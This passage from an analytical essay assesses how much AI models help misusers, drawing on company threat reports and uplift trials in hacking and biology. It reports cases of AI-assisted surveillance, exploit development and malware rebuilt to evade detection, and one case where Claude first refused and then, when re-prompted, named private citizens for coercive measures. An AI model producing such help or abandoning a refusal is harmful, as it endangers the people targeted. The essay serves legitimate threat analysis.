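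The ratings understate what some operations might have achieved, because Anthropic banned several before they could build an audience. For commercial operators, an audience may not be the main goal. High Five used ChatGPT to write pitches and statistical analyses, probably for clients, while its comments received single-digit likes, replies and shares at most. GTG-84005, a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, had dashboards that tracked likes and views. One recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. A client who believes such figures may keep paying even if the campaign persuades no voters.

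The Dark Clark operation is the hardest case to explain if the paperwork did not matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes it alongside an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and also wrote internal reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign content. Yet of the operations OpenAI has disrupted, Dark Clark was the first to reach Category Five.

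Dark Clark's reach probably came more from real researchers than from fluent reports. It controlled a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, which recruited people in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these recruits did research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians, and that much of what the centre published seemed to be their own work. Another Russian front, which OpenAI described in August 2026, relied on copied and misattributed academic work and appears to have reached relatively small audiences. This contrast suggests that the researchers mattered more, though the two operations differed in many other ways.

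The reports may still have kept Dark Clark going, since a superior who hears nothing may stop paying. They could also make the operation harder to manage, because a model can make a poor month's work look impressive. But operators don't always hide poor results. In one update, the Chinese law enforcement user recorded that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

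### When the document is the product

Unlike propaganda, which needs an audience, a surveillance report can be effective with a single reader who has the power to act on it. GTG-14020, an operation that Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, used Claude in place of a team of analysts to monitor religious communities. Claude read material in several languages and filled in templates for personal files, investigative leads and daily digests. These documents recorded each target's activities related to China, any scandals, and anything else that might provide leverage over them. The targets included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, and private citizens.

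Anthropic says this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. This is the largest replacement of clerical staff in any of these cases, but Anthropic does not give the earlier headcount or explain how it knows that AI caused the reduction. At 2,000 investigations a month, one person working 160 hours a month would have less than five minutes to check each one. Several people could spend longer, but they could still easily miss a false claim about a private citizen.

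GTG-14022, probably run by a contractor for the Chinese government, worked on a much smaller scale, processing 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored the articles for political sensitivity, rewrote criticism of China in official terminology and assembled briefings for officials. If an analyst spent twenty minutes on each article, 15 to 30 articles would take five to ten hours, so the system replaced perhaps one or two people. Anthropic says the case involved no new capability and stood out only for how the model fitted into the bureaucracy. Some briefings recommended enforcement action, which officials would still have had to carry out.

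In a related Chinese case, GTG-14021, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user prompted it again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Very little further work was needed before the guidance could lead to harm. Having Claude write a page about ten people saves a police officer perhaps an hour, but the harm to them could be severe, and it has almost nothing to do with how much labour Claude saved.

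Anthropic does not connect any of the Chinese documents to a particular arrest, so their effect is also uncertain. Officials may ignore most of the reports they receive, but these went to offices whose job is to act on them. In Iran, the case-management system used by GTG-34007 had an "action" tab in each person's file. The case that clerical work matters is therefore considerably stronger for surveillance than for propaganda, where finishing a report does not give the operation an audience.

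GTG-17003, a self-described defence intelligence writer in China who led a team of three, used Claude to compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave weapons. Claude helped with research and analysis as well as drafting, so its role went beyond clerical work. Anthropic believes the intended readers were senior Communist Party, military or security officials, but does not say what they did with the material.

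Even where AI replaces many analysts, one company's model may give attackers little extra help, because weaker models can also summarise articles and fill in templates. The status reports that OpenAI saw described Chinese teams running AI models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines for profiling, translation and internal documents. In Mali, a consultant labelled GTG-50027 used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. A locally run model writes the platform's dossiers, so the intelligence service could still produce them after Anthropic banned the consultant's account and ended Claude's help with the software.

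## Coding, exploits and hands-on intrusion

Claim B holds that AI adds most through clerical work. The simplest objection is that a gang that can't break into anything has no victims to keep records on. Uplift also depends on the best available alternative. A spreadsheet or a cheap clerk can replace a model that keeps records, but replacing a model that can get into a well-defended network takes a specialist, whom most criminals can't find or afford.

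Anthropic supports part of this objection in its September 2026 report. It says that cyber operations used to be limited by a shortage of working exploits and of operators skilled enough to use them, neither of which is a shortage of clerical labor. If that is right, the typical attacker is limited by the difficulty of breaking in, and a model that sorts stolen files faster doesn't help. But Anthropic gives no figures for these shortages, and they did not hold everyone back. The booter operators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed did little that resembled hacking.

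### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what hackers want from a model. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched the summaries to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics (broad aims such as reconnaissance).

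| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

In these figures, hackers mostly want help with programming. The study includes only those accounts Anthropic banned that had enough detail to match to the catalogue, and someone who used Claude only for clerical work would have given the researchers little to match. The study therefore shows which technical tasks hackers bring to Claude, but not how common clerical misuse is by comparison.

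It also seems to count each technique once per account, however often the account used it. The observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. Someone who asked for a single malicious script would then count the same as someone who spent six months writing malware.

The mix of observed uses changed slightly over the year. Between the first and second halves, observations of developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The two uses that grew normally come after a break-in.

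### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional security formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. If each component of Anthropic's score were worth up to 33 points, a criminal who had written working malware but had no known victim might get 30, 30 and 0, for a total of 60. Multiplying those components would give a score of 0.

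Anthropic chose addition because it wants to notice that criminal before there is a victim. The resulting score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, with the drawback that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The average risk score was 46.8, but the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. No other technique distinguished high-scoring accounts nearly as well. Several techniques, including logging in to other machines remotely, extracting passwords and packaging collected data, were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group as in the whole sample. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used was no better a predictor.

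This is good evidence that the most worrying users want help inside a victim's network, and it counts against the view that they mainly want clerical help. But part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated, because someone who moves between machines in a victim's network has usually already broken in, which raises the impact component. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking barely changed, but they report no such check for impact.

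The highest-risk group may also be very small. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon, analysed 793 accounts from the first eleven months of the same project. Fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, had a high or critical rating. However, the share rated medium or above rose from about 33.5% in the first half of Anthropic's year to 56.1% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

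### Tools that are neither clerical nor new

Of the 574 accounts that used Claude to develop capabilities, 560 used it for what the catalogue calls malware development. Guru and colleagues' examples of this include custom scripts and automated account management as well as code that hides inside other programs. Managing accounts is logistics if classified by purpose, so the 69% probably includes some clerical work, but nobody can tell how much.

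Most of the rest was technical but not new. Verizon counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique that hackers had sought help with, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in at most one known program. Verizon concludes that AI's main impact is "currently operational", meaning it automates and scales up attacks that defenders already know how to detect.

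An attacker who asks for another version of a common malicious program is asking for routine software engineering, which is neither clerical work nor the discovery of a new exploit. "Operational" help therefore includes more than clerical work. Routine engineering appears to be the most common kind of help that hackers get from Claude, and a classification with only clerical work and new exploits would leave it out.

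How much uplift AI provides here is less clear. If 55 programs already do the job, an attacker's best alternative to AI is often to download one. But security products recognise well-known programs, so a programmer may have to modify the download. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they did not. The human operator mostly stepped in to adjust the workflow. Anthropic points out that a new detection used to slow attackers down, but an actor like this could, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can respond.

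Rebuilding malware is skilled work, but it is also the repetitive maintenance that wore out the booter operators. Automating it helps the attacker in much the same way as automating record-keeping, by removing a known task that never ends, but it requires a model that programs well.

Many requests for malware probably achieved little. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, notes that AI-written malicious code often contains serious errors. Two ransomware families share encryption flaws that come from the same AI tool. The analysis also reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware. Verizon found malware in 63% of breaches, so the two samples or definitions must differ a good deal. Either way, many attackers manage without malware, and the popularity of malware requests shows only what people wanted help with.

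Hackers often seek AI help with phishing, but it isn't clear that this help leads to more breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the ways into a network for which hackers sought Claude's help, more than any other. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Yet phishing was the way in for 16% of the breaches that Verizon studied, the same as the year before. The number of phishing breaches could still have risen while their share stayed the same, and a click does not always lead to a breach. Verizon suggests that AI brings weak writers up to a competent standard, which may not be enough to fool more organisations.

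### Inside the victim's network

The case for technical uplift is stronger once an attacker is inside a company's network. Every company arranges its systems differently, so an intruder has to work out what systems there are, what each stolen password opens and where the valuable data is. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 often left this to the model. According to Anthropic, operators gave it a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it examine the systems, write and run scripts and summarise the results. The operators may very often not have understood the victim's systems themselves.

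In one case, ShinyHunters affiliates using AI went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The best alternative to AI was an experienced intruder, since a keyword search or a low-paid clerk could not have done this. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it does not say how it knows this, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before its affiliates had AI tools.

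AI can give attackers large uplift even when they direct the whole operation themselves. CSIS describes how one capable operator breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, directing every stage while using Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits and survey hundreds of servers. Anthropic likewise found that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

CSIS reports an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups gain the most from AI. Novices often can't tell when a model's code is wrong, and the best state services could already do most of what AI offers. Groups in the middle know enough to check the output but lacked the staff to work at this speed without AI. If CrowdStrike is right, AI helps partly by supplying labour even when the tasks are technical, which is closer to the clerical thesis than to the idea that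 AI turns beginners into experts. Guru and colleagues' finding that low- and mid-skill actors increasingly use models in live operations points the other way, although using a model doesn't mean they succeed with it.

### Whether orchestration is clerical

GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group from the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number and several low-risk actors used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, which means setting up a model to link the stages of an attack, carry them out, and decide from the results what to do next. They expect orchestration to become the main way to tell the most dangerous actors from the rest.

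A single case can't establish that. GTG-1002 also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have raised its impact score regardless of how it organised the work.

Parts of orchestration look clerical, such as dividing an attack into tasks, recording which ones are finished and passing the results to whoever needs them next. Orchestration also requires enough knowledge of networks to judge whether a password from one server is worth trying on another, or whether an exploit that nearly works deserves another hour. Klein called the software that lets a model do any of this the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign.

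Orchestration therefore involves both coordination and technical judgement. Agents would repeat one another's work without coordination, and their attacks would fail without technical judgement, however good their records were. In the handover experiments, good records greatly reduced repeated work but improved success rates less. This suggests that coordination mostly affects how much effort an operation takes, while its success depends mostly on judgement, though the experiments involved repairing software, not breaking into networks.

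Building the framework is largely one-off work, and the amount of work needed has fallen fast. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available frameworks, which according to Anthropic give anyone who downloads them much of the same structure. Work that took GTG-1002 a lot of human effort in 2025 had already been done for a lone political hacker by the spring of 2026. Guru and colleagues' marker may therefore not stay useful for long, because once most attackers can download an orchestrator, having one will be weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

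GTG-50020 also shows why it is hard to separate the contribution of technical skill from that of repetitive work. The group found one route that worked against an AI company, then attacked about thirty such companies in roughly four days, changing its method slightly for each. Finding the route took technical skill, while reusing it was mostly repetition. The two multiply to determine the number of possible victims, so a better exploit helps more when a group can repeat it many times, and orchestration doesn't help a group that has no way in.

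### New flaws

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents kept a campaign memory, also ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its agents examined the software inside network appliances, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits, tested them on copies in the group's lab and revised them until they worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In a longer effort against a major security product, the group found several previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in its lab.

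This work is not clerical, and it is the best evidence in the September report that AI can relieve a shortage of exploits. But Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen possible new flaws turned out to be real, or whether any of them got the group into a victim's network. The group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations. It also used weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels to get into networks, so even a group with its own supply of exploits did not always need them.

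CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the foundry as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, which probably overstates the uplift. They were only part of the group, and one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The students were not novices, and some of what the group achieved presumably came from its own expertise.

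The foundry also depended on good records. The agents compared each suspected flaw with a body of knowledge they had built up, and had to produce evidence for their findings. Some of the gain in finding flaws may therefore have come from records of earlier work, which a purely technical account would omit.

The clearest example of a new flaw being used against real victims comes from GTG-50029, the French-speaking political hacker. The flaw was in WordPress, which runs many websites, and let the hacker create an administrator account without a valid password. Claude helped write and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four websites. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude or the hacker first noticed the flaw.

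The hacker got into at least 14 organisations, so this exploit probably accounts for a minority of them. In one of the other cases, a campaign platform had left a search function exposed, so agents needed persistence more than discovery to take about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

### Old techniques, new flaws

Two statements in Anthropic's report seem to play down these discoveries. One is that the risk from AI is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" than in developing exploits at scale. The other is that none of the operations depended on an "entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen".

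The second statement is consistent with the discoveries because a technique is a general method, while a flaw is a particular mistake in a particular product. GTG-50029's flaw was new, but creating a false administrator account is a familiar way to take over a website. The same distinction limits Verizon's finding that hackers rarely sought help with rare techniques. ATT&CK classes an exploit for a zero-day under the same heading as one for a ten-year-old flaw, so a measure based on ATT&CK would not show even a sharp rise in zero-days.

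For a defender, the distinction offers limited comfort, because monitoring may catch the familiar technique only after the attacker has broken in.

The first statement is nearly true by definition, because the attack chain includes exploitation and the risk across the whole chain can't be smaller than the risk from one part. Anthropic also reports that attackers now delegate reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and data processing to models. Exploitation and tool development are plainly technical, while the other two are partly technical and partly clerical. The list supports the view that AI helps throughout an attack, but not that it helps most with clerical work.

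The first statement is also in tension with Anthropic's remark that a shortage of working exploits used to hold attackers back. If AI is ending that shortage, exploit development should be one of the main areas of growing risk. Both can be true if most of the attackers in the report did not need new exploits. Anthropic says they used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched devices. The shortage would then have limited a smaller number of attackers with better-defended targets.

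### AI-found flaws in real attacks

The clearest evidence from outside Anthropic is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), which described the first zero-day exploit that its researchers believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, whose developer had written in an exception that contradicted the authentication check. Google's researchers say that conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because the code runs as intended, whereas a language model can detect the contradiction.

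Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Its researchers had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, but they did not think the model was Google's own. Some people suspected Claude Mythos, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, but Google thought that unlikely.

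Google says its discovery of the flaw may have prevented the planned attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with it. The exploit also required a valid username and password for each account. A mass attack would therefore have needed someone to collect, test and update a large, accurate list of stolen passwords, and the new exploit would have made that record-keeping more valuable.

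The same Google report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's researchers say the resulting collection would have been impractical to manage without AI. Each check is technical, but sorting through thousands of entries to keep the ones that work is close to triage. Even so, the report says that attackers, like everyone else, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting.

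Later evidence shows more autonomy. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a September 2026 study by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, prompted two similar news reports. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited flaws with no human input. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers are adopting teams of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

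The flaws in the November case already had patches, so they were not zero-days. Such flaws are still useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install patches. Verizon looked at flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, and found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the ones on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. About 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost daily dated from before 2024.

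An attacker who can turn a newly published flaw into an exploit within hours has weeks to use it before targets patch. Exploiting published flaws falls between routine tool-building and discovering new ones, since someone else has already found the flaw. It may also be where AI is now changing break-ins most. In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20%. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time.

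Verizon does not show that AI caused this rise. Exploitation had been growing for several years, and *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest frontier models. About 32% of the methods of initial access that hackers asked Claude for help with also involved exploiting flaws. The similarity to Verizon's 31% is probably a coincidence, because Verizon counted successful breaches rather than requests to a model.

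### What stronger models change

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts in testing, and identified thousands of serious flaws. Guru and colleagues judged it nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing. CSIS concluded at the time that a significant gap remained between what a laboratory could do and what attackers were using.

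Apart from the one case of illicit copying, the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved only Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are on the weaker side of that gap. The attackers in these cases relied on familiar methods, but as far as Anthropic could tell, they were not using its best model for finding new ones, so their behaviour is not a reliable guide to what attackers will do in future.

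Restricted access and safeguards may explain the absence of such cases, and Anthropic may also have missed some. A lack of interest is less likely, because GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model before its release, all of which failed. These criminals already had working access to several companies' models, so they evidently thought a better one was worth the effort, although Anthropic does not say what they wanted it for.

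In the Google DeepMind survey, preparing malicious code and using flaws to gain control made up 45.8% of the work in the average attack. If a model did both instantly, the whole attack would be roughly 1.84 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Reconnaissance and actions on objectives, the phases with most of the searching and sorting, would then make up about two-thirds of the remaining work. A model like Mythos would therefore make clerical work a larger share of what a skilled group still has to do.

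That calculation assumes an attacker who could already carry out every phase. For someone who could not otherwise have finished the attack, a model that writes the exploit makes it possible. Amdahl's law can't express this change, which is the best reason to think that exploits could matter far more than their share of the hours suggests.

Even then, an extortionist who got in would have to find something worth paying for and set a believable price, since 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay.

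Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but a fix protects only those who install it. CSIS also notes that many of the most damaging exploits Mythos produced chained several flaws together, so defenders could stop an attack by catching any one of them. An attacker who gets through still has to move around the network unnoticed, and the highest-scoring accounts in Anthropic's study were already asking Claude to do this hands-on work.

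## What controlled studies of uplift measured

Uplift trials have a comparison group, which reports of real misuse lack. Researchers give every volunteer the same task and randomly choose who can use a model. If the groups are large enough, they should be about equally able, so a difference in results is probably due to the model.

If 30% of people with a model succeed and 20% of those without one do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. In a small trial, this interval can be wide enough to include both 1, which means no effect, and 3, which means a tripled success rate.

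### Why a trial can miss clerical help

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent at the laboratory bench and 40 spent finding suppliers, placing orders and keeping notes. If a model halves those 40 hours, the project takes 80 hours and goes 1.25 times as fast. A trial that stocks the laboratory in advance and scores only the bench work would measure none of this gain. Even a trial that included the clerical work would miss it if every participant had 200 hours and the researchers recorded only who finished.

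Measured uplift also depends on how difficult the task is. AI for Less Suffering quotes a September 2025 Anthropic post about a small laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift. All participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the model had little room to help.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a standard three-day procedure. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had finished. The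 paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

Staff supplied all the materials and helped anyone who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much. They suggest making future tasks harder with time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. The last two would add some clerical work, because volunteers would have to notice what was missing or keep notes good enough to trace the labelling mistake.

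Most of these trials compare the model with the internet, which Anthropic explains is the most easily accessible alternative. This comparison makes sense when the model mainly contributes knowledge. For clerical work, the best alternative is more likely a spreadsheet or a colleague, but volunteers in these trials work alone.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results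 without knowing who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
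| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

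Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (interval of one to eleven days). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without, which was a significant difference. However, the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for the chance that one would look significant by luck.

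The trial hardly tested clerical work. Participants received goals without instructions, so they had to plan, but the researchers did not score their plans. Participants chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and the researchers recorded each request. In the DNA assembly task, participants with access to models submitted their first request sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often named the wrong ones. The researchers kept participants' laboratory notebooks but did not score them.

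The study also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which it lists as a limitation. A real project would have to find suppliers willing to sell, pay them and keep track of deliveries. Participants did have to manage several tasks over eight weeks, so a model could have raised their success rate indirectly by keeping their schedule in order, but any such benefit was too small to detect. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which gives no sign that models spared people much tedious work.

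The result is also dated, because most of the models came from the first half of 2025 and later ones are considerably more capable.

### Plans and questions on a screen

Models helped far more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high.

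The models made no significant difference on one long virology task, where people with access to them scored 0.534 and people without access scored 0.582. Both groups had received the paper describing the system they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. If so, providing the paper was enough to hide the uplift. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

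The gap between results on screen and in the laboratory supports the argument in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests arguably miss physical obstacles and that laboratory studies with people are probably needed. But clerical work mostly happens on a screen, so a model's poor results in the laboratory are little reason to think it would be bad at ordering or filing.

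Anthropic's acquisition trials come closest to testing logistics. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

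"Acquisition" here seems to mean the whole process of obtaining a weapon, of which purchasing is only one part. The participants never had to carry out their plans or deal with supplier refusals and late deliveries, so the trial measured whether Claude improves a planning document. In an earlier round, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Later trials required more specialised plans. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published report) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. People assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by the older Claude Opus 4.6. The trial measured expert knowledge much more than administrative work.

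In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trials for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had published one in early 2024. That trial tested 50 biologists and 50 students on written questions about making a biological threat, and GPT-4 did not significantly improve their answers.

### A hacking trial that counted written reports

One cyber trial includes some clerical work in its measured outcome. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 participants attack identical practice networks for eight hours each. The researchers paired participants mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One member of each pair could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and the other could not use any language model.

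The group with the model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the group without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score came from someone working without a model. Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a 2024 study in which 62 employees tried a hacking exercise, had found no significant benefit from the company's Llama 3 model.

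Yu and colleagues took the findings from participants' written reports and checked each one against the evidence, so a weakness that someone exploited but forgot to report would not have counted. Everyone in the group with access to the model used it to help write their report, so faster or fuller reporting may explain some of the difference in findings. It probably does not explain the difference in reaching the internal network, because anyone who got that far would likely have mentioned it.

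The model was not very reliable at clerical work. Experts rejected 25.5% of the 411 findings claimed by its users, compared with about 19% of the 139 claimed by the other group. One report attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine. In two other cases, the model left earlier results out of a report and found them in its own records only after the participant asked it to look.

The researchers also counted 1,131 times that participants stepped in to direct or correct the model, and 18.5% of these interventions came during work to organise results and write reports. This is one of the few measurements of how much human attention the paperwork in a simulated attack needs, but it doesn't show how long the interventions took.

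Neither this trial nor the biology trials included a large backlog of stolen files to sort. The nearest evidence is from a defensive task in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), which found that working with a model significantly improved people's ability to detect intrusions in tables of network data, although they had little experience with such data. Picking out suspicious entries from a long table is similar to triage, but an attacker sorting stolen mail has no list of correct answers to learn from.

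| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result | Clerical tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Internet | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Requests from a stocked inventory |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | One three-day laboratory procedure | Internet | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt | None scored |
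| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer tasks | Internet | About 17% against 5% accuracy | Literature searches, scored only through the answers |
| Anthropic, acquisition trials | 8 to 10 per group | A written plan | Internet | Notable uplift | Planning on paper |
| Yu and colleagues | 40, in matched pairs | Eight-hour attack on a practice network | Same tools, no language model | 15.3 against 5.6 valid findings | Notes and a final report, not scored separately |

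### Scientists who used Claude for paperwork

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development but could also lead to vaccines or medicines. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases have no comparison group, but they include kinds of paperwork that none of the trials tested.

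In one case, a researcher planning experiments on a dangerous virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". This use of "clerical" is broad, because it goes beyond tasks like tidying data and editing a paper to include coming up with a study and designing it, which is scientific work even when a model does it badly. Anthropic seems to have used the word to describe how basic the help was.

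The case is also poor evidence that such researchers mainly want clerical help, because Anthropic's safeguards had limited this researcher to its weakest class of models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could not do expert-level biology. Anthropic believes one of its more capable models would have provided substantially more uplift.

In a second case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, so Claude did some of the scientific work as well as the writing.

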